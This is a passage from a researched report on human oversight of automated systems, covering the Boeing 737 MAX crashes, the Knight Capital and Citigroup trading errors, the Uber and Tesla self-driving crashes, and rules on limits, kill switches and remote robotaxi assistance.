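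By the time of the second crash, pilots knew that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew followed the instructions and cut power to the electric trim motor, which MCAS used to push the nose down. But the engines were still at takeoff thrust, and at that speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that the crew could not turn the manual wheel to bring the nose up. They then apparently restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

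Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in a 2019 report that Boeing had tested how crews responded to the stabiliser movement without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In 2020, investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

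The designers of both aircraft thus relied on pilots as a safeguard without adequate evidence that it would work. The A330's safety case depended on crews quickly diagnosing a loss of airspeed, and the MAX's depended on crews identifying a runaway stabiliser almost at once. In the terms of the refund calculation, both companies had assumed that a reviewer would catch a large share of failures.

#### Who answered for it

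The pilots died, and the first person tried over the MAX was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the programme. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS while the agency was deciding what training pilots needed. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how the system had changed and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

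The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. The department made a new deal in 2025 that required no guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November.

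Under the deal, Boeing agreed to pay $444.5 million to victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor thought he had no power to refuse the dismissal, but he held that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). On 31 March 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the families' challenge. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused in May to rehear the case. Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, the US criminal case has ended without a conviction.

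The families' lawyer argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure to the FAA would have led to training that prevented both crashes. He represents one side, but O'Connor accepted the link between the deception and the deaths when he ruled that the dead were victims of the crime. Training alone may not have been enough, though, since the Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and had started the right procedure.

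A civil jury in Chicago ordered Boeing to pay nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight, and Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports another award over the same accident. Boeing had accepted responsibility for the crash, so the Stumo trial concerned only the amount of compensation. Stumo's mother, Nadia Milleron, said in Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash* that the trial "was not about accountability", because it did not reveal who at Boeing had made which decisions.

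The FAA was both the victim of the alleged fraud and the agency that had approved the aircraft. The House investigators criticised its weak oversight and its reliance on Boeing employees to do its certification work. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened certification and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a steep angle. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, an expense Boeing had worked to spare its customers.

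### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that operators who only watch would lose their manual skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew some parts of a flight with full automation and some by hand. In the hardest condition, they flew by hand without the flight director, working out what to do from the basic instruments. The experimenters counted the tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course, and asked the pilots what they had been thinking about.

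The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom practised, which was better than Bainbridge expected. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse at these tasks. This may be because people keep such skills by following what the automation does, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot establish that, since tired or less able pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse.

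The experiment tested each pilot at only one point in his career, so it could not measure how much skill he had lost. According to NASA slides summarising the research, hand-eye skills last "if once well-learned". The copilots of Air France 447 had never practised manual flying at high altitude, so their rough handling there was probably not due to faded skill. Their failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with a procedure looks more like the weakness that Casner and colleagues found, though surprise and a poor display also contributed.

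### How training changed

The main American reform followed a different accident, in February 2009, when a Colgan Air crew stalled a small airliner near Buffalo, New York. Congress ordered better stall training the following year. The FAA's resulting rule, 14 CFR 121.423, took full effect in March 2019 and requires airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall and from an upset (an unintended extreme attitude or speed). They must also practise flying by hand at low speed and after losing reliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the Air France emergency. European rules go further for new commercial pilots, who since December 2019 have had to practise upset recovery in a real aeroplane as well as study it on the ground.

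These exercises fill the most obvious gaps, but a pilot who knows that a session covers stalls is not learning to recognise an unexpected one. The BEA's criticism of predictable simulator sessions therefore applies to the new exercises too, unless instructors vary the symptoms and the timing.

The FAA has relied on non-binding advice for ordinary flights. In 2013 it issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Its 2022 advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*, treats manual flying, the use of automation and the monitoring of both as parts of one job, and recommends training for each. How much practice a pilot gets therefore still depends largely on the airline. Casner's results also suggest that the kind of practice matters. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director practises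 manual control, the skill that needed practice least. If he also turns off the flight director and works out the next step himself, he practises the skills that were weaker in the simulator.

### Cockpits with fewer pilots

While regulators were asking pilots to practise more, manufacturers were exploring whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. Under one proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise while the other rested. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay in the cockpit, and airlines would save money by carrying fewer. A more ambitious proposal would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

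The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led a study of both ideas for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned it. The final report in 2025 concluded that with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, and would have no colleague to check his actions. The resting pilot might need time to become fully alert after waking. The study did not show that reduced crews are always less safe, and better technology might change the result. But it put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot.

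Air France 447 suggests how little time a resting pilot might have. Its captain was back in the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and by then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen the climb that caused the stall, and his colleagues could not explain it. The crash also shows that a second person at the controls does not guarantee safety, since the monitoring pilot noticed the climb within half a minute and told his colleague to descend, but did not stop the climb. Still, a pilot alone in the cockpit would have had nobody to give that instruction.

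## Automated trading and the Knight Capital loss

A pilot watching an autopilot may have a few minutes to step in when it fails, but a stock-trading program can send thousands of orders in a few seconds. Nobody can approve each one, and a person watching may not be able to stop many of them. Brokers accept this because automated trading is faster and often cheaper.

Knight Capital Americas, a broker based in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published the fullest account of what happened, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

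### How the orders got out

The program, called SMARS, was an order router that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, originally counted shares as they traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop sending orders.

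In the summer of 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading programme for small investors, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation. As a result, the flag still switched on Power Peg on that server, while it switched on the new code on the other seven.

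At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for every parent order it received, because the count that should have stopped it no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per order.

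Senior staff noticed when the market opened that large positions were building up in one internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held several kinds of position, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones were coming from. They were on the loop but had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

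The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders carrying the flag then set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's engineers had to diagnose a system that was still running and losing about $10 million a minute, whereas the people in the takeover experiments had to make decisions after an expert system had failed.

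By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate quotes in the live market, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

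### Limits that reject an order

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders whose price or size is out of range and orders that look like duplicates.

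Knight's main monitoring tool measured positions after the trades happened, so it could show a breach but not prevent one. The rule requires a check before the trade that covers the total as well as each order. If a router repeats a small order thousands of times, each order can look normal on its own. The refund shop needed a cap on the day's total payments for the same reason.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", except for some regulatory checks that it may assign by contract to another registered broker. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker providing access may adjust the limits during the day. Customers who trade through the broker's connection would often like looser limits, and the broker bears much of the risk if they cannot pay. The broker may use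 another company's software for the checks, but it must investigate for itself whether the software works. The staff also note that the rule covers both manual and computer-generated orders.

Every year, the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive had believed the controls were compliant. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements in support. They relied on reviews that mostly listed Knight's existing controls, and staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate a control or just confirm that it existed. None of the reviews considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so the certificate made the chief executive accountable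 for the controls without ensuring that anyone had examined that risk.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so Knight was punished mainly by the loss itself, whereas passengers and crew suffered most of the harm in the air crashes. In its order, the SEC charged only the firm, not the technician or the chief executive.

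### Making named people responsible

After the Knight Capital loss, American regulators extended personal registration to the people who build trading algorithms. The brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), explains the change in *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016). Since 30 January 2017, anyone at a FINRA member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares and certain related securities has had to pass the Series 57 examination and register as a securities trader. The same requirement applies to anyone who supervises that work day to day.

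Under the notice, the rule does not cover software that only suggests trades or builds a recommended portfolio, but it applies if the software can also send orders. A junior programmer does not have to register, but the lead developer does, even if a registered head trader chose the strategy. FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product would comply with the rules.

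Registration might not have prevented Knight's loss. SMARS would count as an algorithm under the notice because it split parent orders into child orders, so its lead developer would have to register. But the notice exempts staff who only connect an algorithm to a firm's systems, and the technician who missed the eighth server was probably doing such work. FINRA separately advised firms to track code changes and require approval for them, which is more relevant to what went wrong.

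European rules put more weight on who authorises the system's use. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), summarises the duties under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, whose requirements British regulators also apply. A firm must have enough trained technical, legal, risk and compliance staff. Only a person designated by senior management can authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update, and only with trading limits already in place. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once (a kill function). Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of algorithmic trading and must be in contact with the people who can use the kill function. The firm must also assess its algorithms and controls each year and write a validation report.

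The American registration rule requires designers to show that they know the regulations, and the European sign-off identifies who allowed the system into the market, but a firm could satisfy both and still have the wrong limits.

### A warning the trader could dismiss

The FCA's decision concerned Citigroup's London trading business. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

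The trader checked the size in one field on the screen. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable and the system had substituted −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them. The next safeguard was a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader chose the option to override every warning that could be overridden.

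| Safeguard | Could the trader dismiss it? | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings in the pop-up | Yes | Nothing |
| Hard limits on the order for each stock | No | 58 orders, $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | Yes | Nothing |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | No | 7 orders, $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | 242 orders, $163 billion, some already partly sold |

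The trader noticed a strange figure in another system and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Most of the basket was still unsold because the trading program was spreading the sale over the day. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people assigned to monitor trading did not catch the error. The desk that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering staff were telephoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out most of the suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

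One mistake cannot show how often the pop-up had prevented others, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the regulator that oversees the safety of British banks, contains evidence that traders routinely dismissed it. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that correctly warned of a problem, and explained that traders often received it because of market data problems. Three months earlier, Citigroup's auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. The traders had learned that the pop-up usually did not matter, much as people do with permission prompts in coding tools.

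A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added one 11 days after the error. A hard limit also has to be low enough to catch mistakes. The existing limit on a single stock was $2 billion, more than thirty times the whole sale the trader intended. The new basket limit was $4 billion, so a mistaken $3 billion order would still go through unless another control caught it.

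Firms can also weaken their limits over time. Citigroup loosened one automatic control in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the 2022 error. In another system, traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. In January 2021, the business asked its technology team to turn off some redundant checks, but a software bug meant that this also disabled the check for duplicate orders. That May, the firm generated more than a million orders in one stock. An exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's own monitors missed it because they relied on notifications from the disabled check.

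The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, after discounts for settling. They did not name the trader in their notices. The Prudential Regulation Authority called the typing error the immediate cause but held that the firm's controls should have stopped it. Barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) described the case as the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

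### Which rules need predictable software

A limit on total orders works even if no one has predicted how the software will fail. It could have halted Knight's router whether the fault was old code or a customer's typing error. A software agent that buys office supplies could have the same kind of limit. But the limit works in trading because each order has a size and a price and passes through a connection the broker controls. A misleading email from an agent to a customer has no amount to count toward a limit. An agent with passwords to several services may also have no single point where the company using it can check everything it does.

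The kill function has a similar weakness, because it can cancel only orders that have not yet traded. Citigroup still had billions of dollars of those orders when the trader intervened. But an agent that has deleted a file or published a document may leave nothing to cancel, so switching it off prevents only further actions.

The requirement to test before use depends much more on predictability. Power Peg was dangerous but consistent, and the SEC thought that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing count. An agent built on a language model may handle the same request correctly several times and then get it wrong. If it makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, and the cases are independent, the chance that it passes 100 test cases without an error is

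0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A firm would need to run about 3,000 tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to cases like those tested.

FINRA's definition of a significant modification also assumes that software changes its behaviour mainly when someone changes the code. A new benchmark for the strategy generally counts as significant, while a new data supplier generally does not. If an agent reads documents and messages, new data can change its decisions as much as new code would. The company that supplies the agent's underlying model may also update it without anyone at the broker changing the algorithm.

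Another problem with the registration rule is that nobody at a broker has to register as the designer of an algorithm if another company designed it and the broker does not significantly modify it. FINRA still holds the broker responsible for what the algorithm does, and the person who monitors it must be a registered trader. A broker that bought a ready-made trading agent could therefore comply with a single registered monitor who did not help design the agent and cannot inspect how it reaches its decisions.

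## Drivers, self-driving cars and who is blamed for a crash

Knight Capital bore most of the cost of its own faulty software, but a self-driving car that fails may kill someone who never agreed to rely on it. The police will then want to know who was driving, which depends partly on what the car's makers designed it to do.

### Where the duty to watch the road changes hands

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. These are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the current standard, a person using a feature at levels 0 to 2 is driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and their hands are off the wheel. At levels 3 to 5, a person is not driving while the feature is on, even if they are in the driver's seat. The system is therefore responsible for watching the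 road from level 3 up.

| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Gives warnings, or helps with either steering or speed | Drives |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Watches constantly and corrects mistakes |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, while the system is on |
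| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

At level 2, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At level 3, the system warns the driver before they need to take over. Under an earlier version of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the system was expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the driver to take control.

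The levels classify systems by what their designers intend, and a court can still find a driver, an employer or a manufacturer at fault. Level 2 also depends on drivers continuing to pay attention, which people in the monitoring experiments found hard.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

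The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of an impact, and relied on the safety driver to act instead.

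Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. At 45 mph, the Volvo travelled roughly 300 feet in between. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It also criticised Arizona for supervising the tests too loosely, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

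Several of Uber's decisions made the safety driver more important and her job harder. The company switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. It had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so in its view Uber should have planned for it.

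Prosecutors nevertheless charged only Vasquez. An Arizona county attorney announced in March 2019 that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

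The prosecution is consistent with the NTSB's findings, because the NTSB does not assign legal fault and put the driver's distraction first among the causes. But convicting only the driver did not change the conditions that made her distraction likely, which is why critics use the case as an example of a moral crumple zone. Uber was the party able to change those conditions, and it did so after the crash by putting a second person back in each car, monitoring drivers' attention as they drove, and leaving the Volvo's emergency braking on.

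### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury in Miami divided fault between the driver and the company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

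Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and he knew he was supposed to watch the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, the jurors found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. Of this, $19.5 million was for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million.

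In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August.

The Chamber and other business groups want the appeals court to throw out the verdict because, they argue, it would require carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a manufacturer could defend weak driver monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring was just as weak. If it disagrees, manufacturers may not find out which features they should have added until a jury decides after a crash.

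The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment. If it doesn't, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's $42.6 million share, the limit would be about $128 million.

### How people divide blame in experiments

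In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, only the secondary driver made a mistake, by overriding the primary driver's safe course and steering into the pedestrian. In others, both made mistakes, because the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in.

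When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. But when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the crash that killed Herzberg, as they do in many crashes at level 2. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve carmakers. He thought regulators might have to correct for this.

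*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 study in *Scientific Reports*, found that participants blamed the driver most even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is a reason to doubt that people blame drivers because they overestimate how well a person can supervise a car. Explaining the out-of-the-loop problem to the public, or to a jury, may therefore change fewer judgements than one would hope.

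Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed both humans and machines more for mistakes in simple situations than in difficult ones, but blamed machines more in both. This appears to contradict Awad and colleagues' result, probably because the two studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a self-driving car with a human driving a car, while Awad and colleagues asked about a human and a machine in the same car. Both results can be true, and together they suggest that a manufacturer attracts less blame if there is a person behind the wheel, whether or not that person could have prevented the crash.

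The Miami jurors, who heard about three weeks of evidence, also put the larger share of fault on the human, but they found the carmaker partly at fault too. A single verdict cannot show whether other juries will follow the pattern in the experiments.

### Britain's answer

The Miami jurors divided the blame six years after the crash, whereas Britain has tried to decide in advance who will be responsible. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person watching. Each must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. This will typically be the carmaker or the software developer, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The company must be of good repute, have the money to meet its obligations,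 and ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the legal test for self-driving.

Some vehicles will still need a person inside who can take over. The UK government explains that this person is the driver while the self-driving feature is off and becomes the "user-in-charge" when it is on. A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities pursue the company. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

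Under these rules, a man in McGee's position could look for his phone without committing an offence if the government had authorised his car to drive itself on that road. With a level 2 system like Autopilot, he would still be the driver, and the immunity would not apply.

When a person needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand, a signal that gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. The immunity lasts through that period. If the user-in-charge has not taken over by the end, they become answerable for the driving again, but the car must still be able to handle the lack of response safely, for example by stopping.

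A robotaxi may have nobody inside who can drive. For such vehicles the Act provides for licensed operators, companies that must detect and resolve problems during a journey. Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a self-driving car injures someone, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Unlike the plaintiffs in Miami, the victim therefore does not have to prove that the car was defective.

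Most of this system is not yet in operation. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In December 2025, the government was still collecting evidence on transition demands and operator licensing through *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. In June 2026, it began consulting on ten draft safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). No court has therefore had to decide where a user-in-charge's immunity ends.

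New marketing rules will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027. They are meant to stop companies from presenting driver assistance as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A driver who believes a level 2 car is driving itself may stop watching the road while still legally responsible for the car.

### How long a driver needs to take over

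The Act does not fix the length of the warning in seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. But drivers respond faster when a situation is urgent, and many of the experiments used urgent situations by design. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and people who had been reading took longer.

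These figures measure when a driver takes the controls, not how well they then drive. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control.

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international standard for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop by itself. That is almost four times the average takeover time in Zhang's analysis, but less than half the longest that Eriksson and Stanton recorded. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

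A slow response need not cause a crash, because the car keeps driving and then stops. But if British regulators chose a ten-second transition period, some users-in-charge would become legally responsible for a car before they had taken control of it, and others would have their hands on the wheel without yet understanding the traffic around them. A longer warning would protect them better, but a car cannot always predict half a minute ahead that it will need help. Carmakers can avoid part of this problem by building cars that never need the person inside to take over.

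### The people who advise robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have done that, but their cars still meet situations the software cannot handle, such as an unusual road closure. The car then contacts a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who views its camera feeds and sends back advice. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about this work. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the answers.

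At most of these companies, the assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks and bought Uber's self-driving unit after the Tempe crash, replied that its assistants can only give information or advice, which the truck follows only if it can do so safely. May Mobility's assistants can suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle has proposed. Waymo's assistants have tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

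Tesla gives its assistants more control. They can move a robotaxi a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

In remote assistance, a person makes a recommendation and the software decides whether to act on it, which reverses the usual arrangement for decision support. The exception is when Tesla's staff take direct control. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car often requests advice because its software cannot interpret the scene well, so it may be unable to tell when the advice is wrong. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The assistant had real authority over the car in that case, although the software formally made the decision.

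#### How many cars each assistant covers

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. Each request from a car goes to the next available assistant with the right certification, who usually answers within seconds, so assistants do not watch a fixed group of cars. Many requests end before anyone answers because the car resolves the problem itself.

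The ratio is a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people. If each request took an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour on average, so the staff could answer about one request for every three miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo called such figures trade secrets. Markey's office argued that the public needs them to judge how autonomous the cars are.

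#### Training and qualifications

Waymo trains its assistants with lectures, shadowing, simulations based on recorded events and supervised work on live requests. They must pass a separate test for each type of request and recertify every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they have had more training. Tesla combines classroom lessons with time behind the wheel. Its assistants normally spend 7.5 hours of a shift at their screens, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

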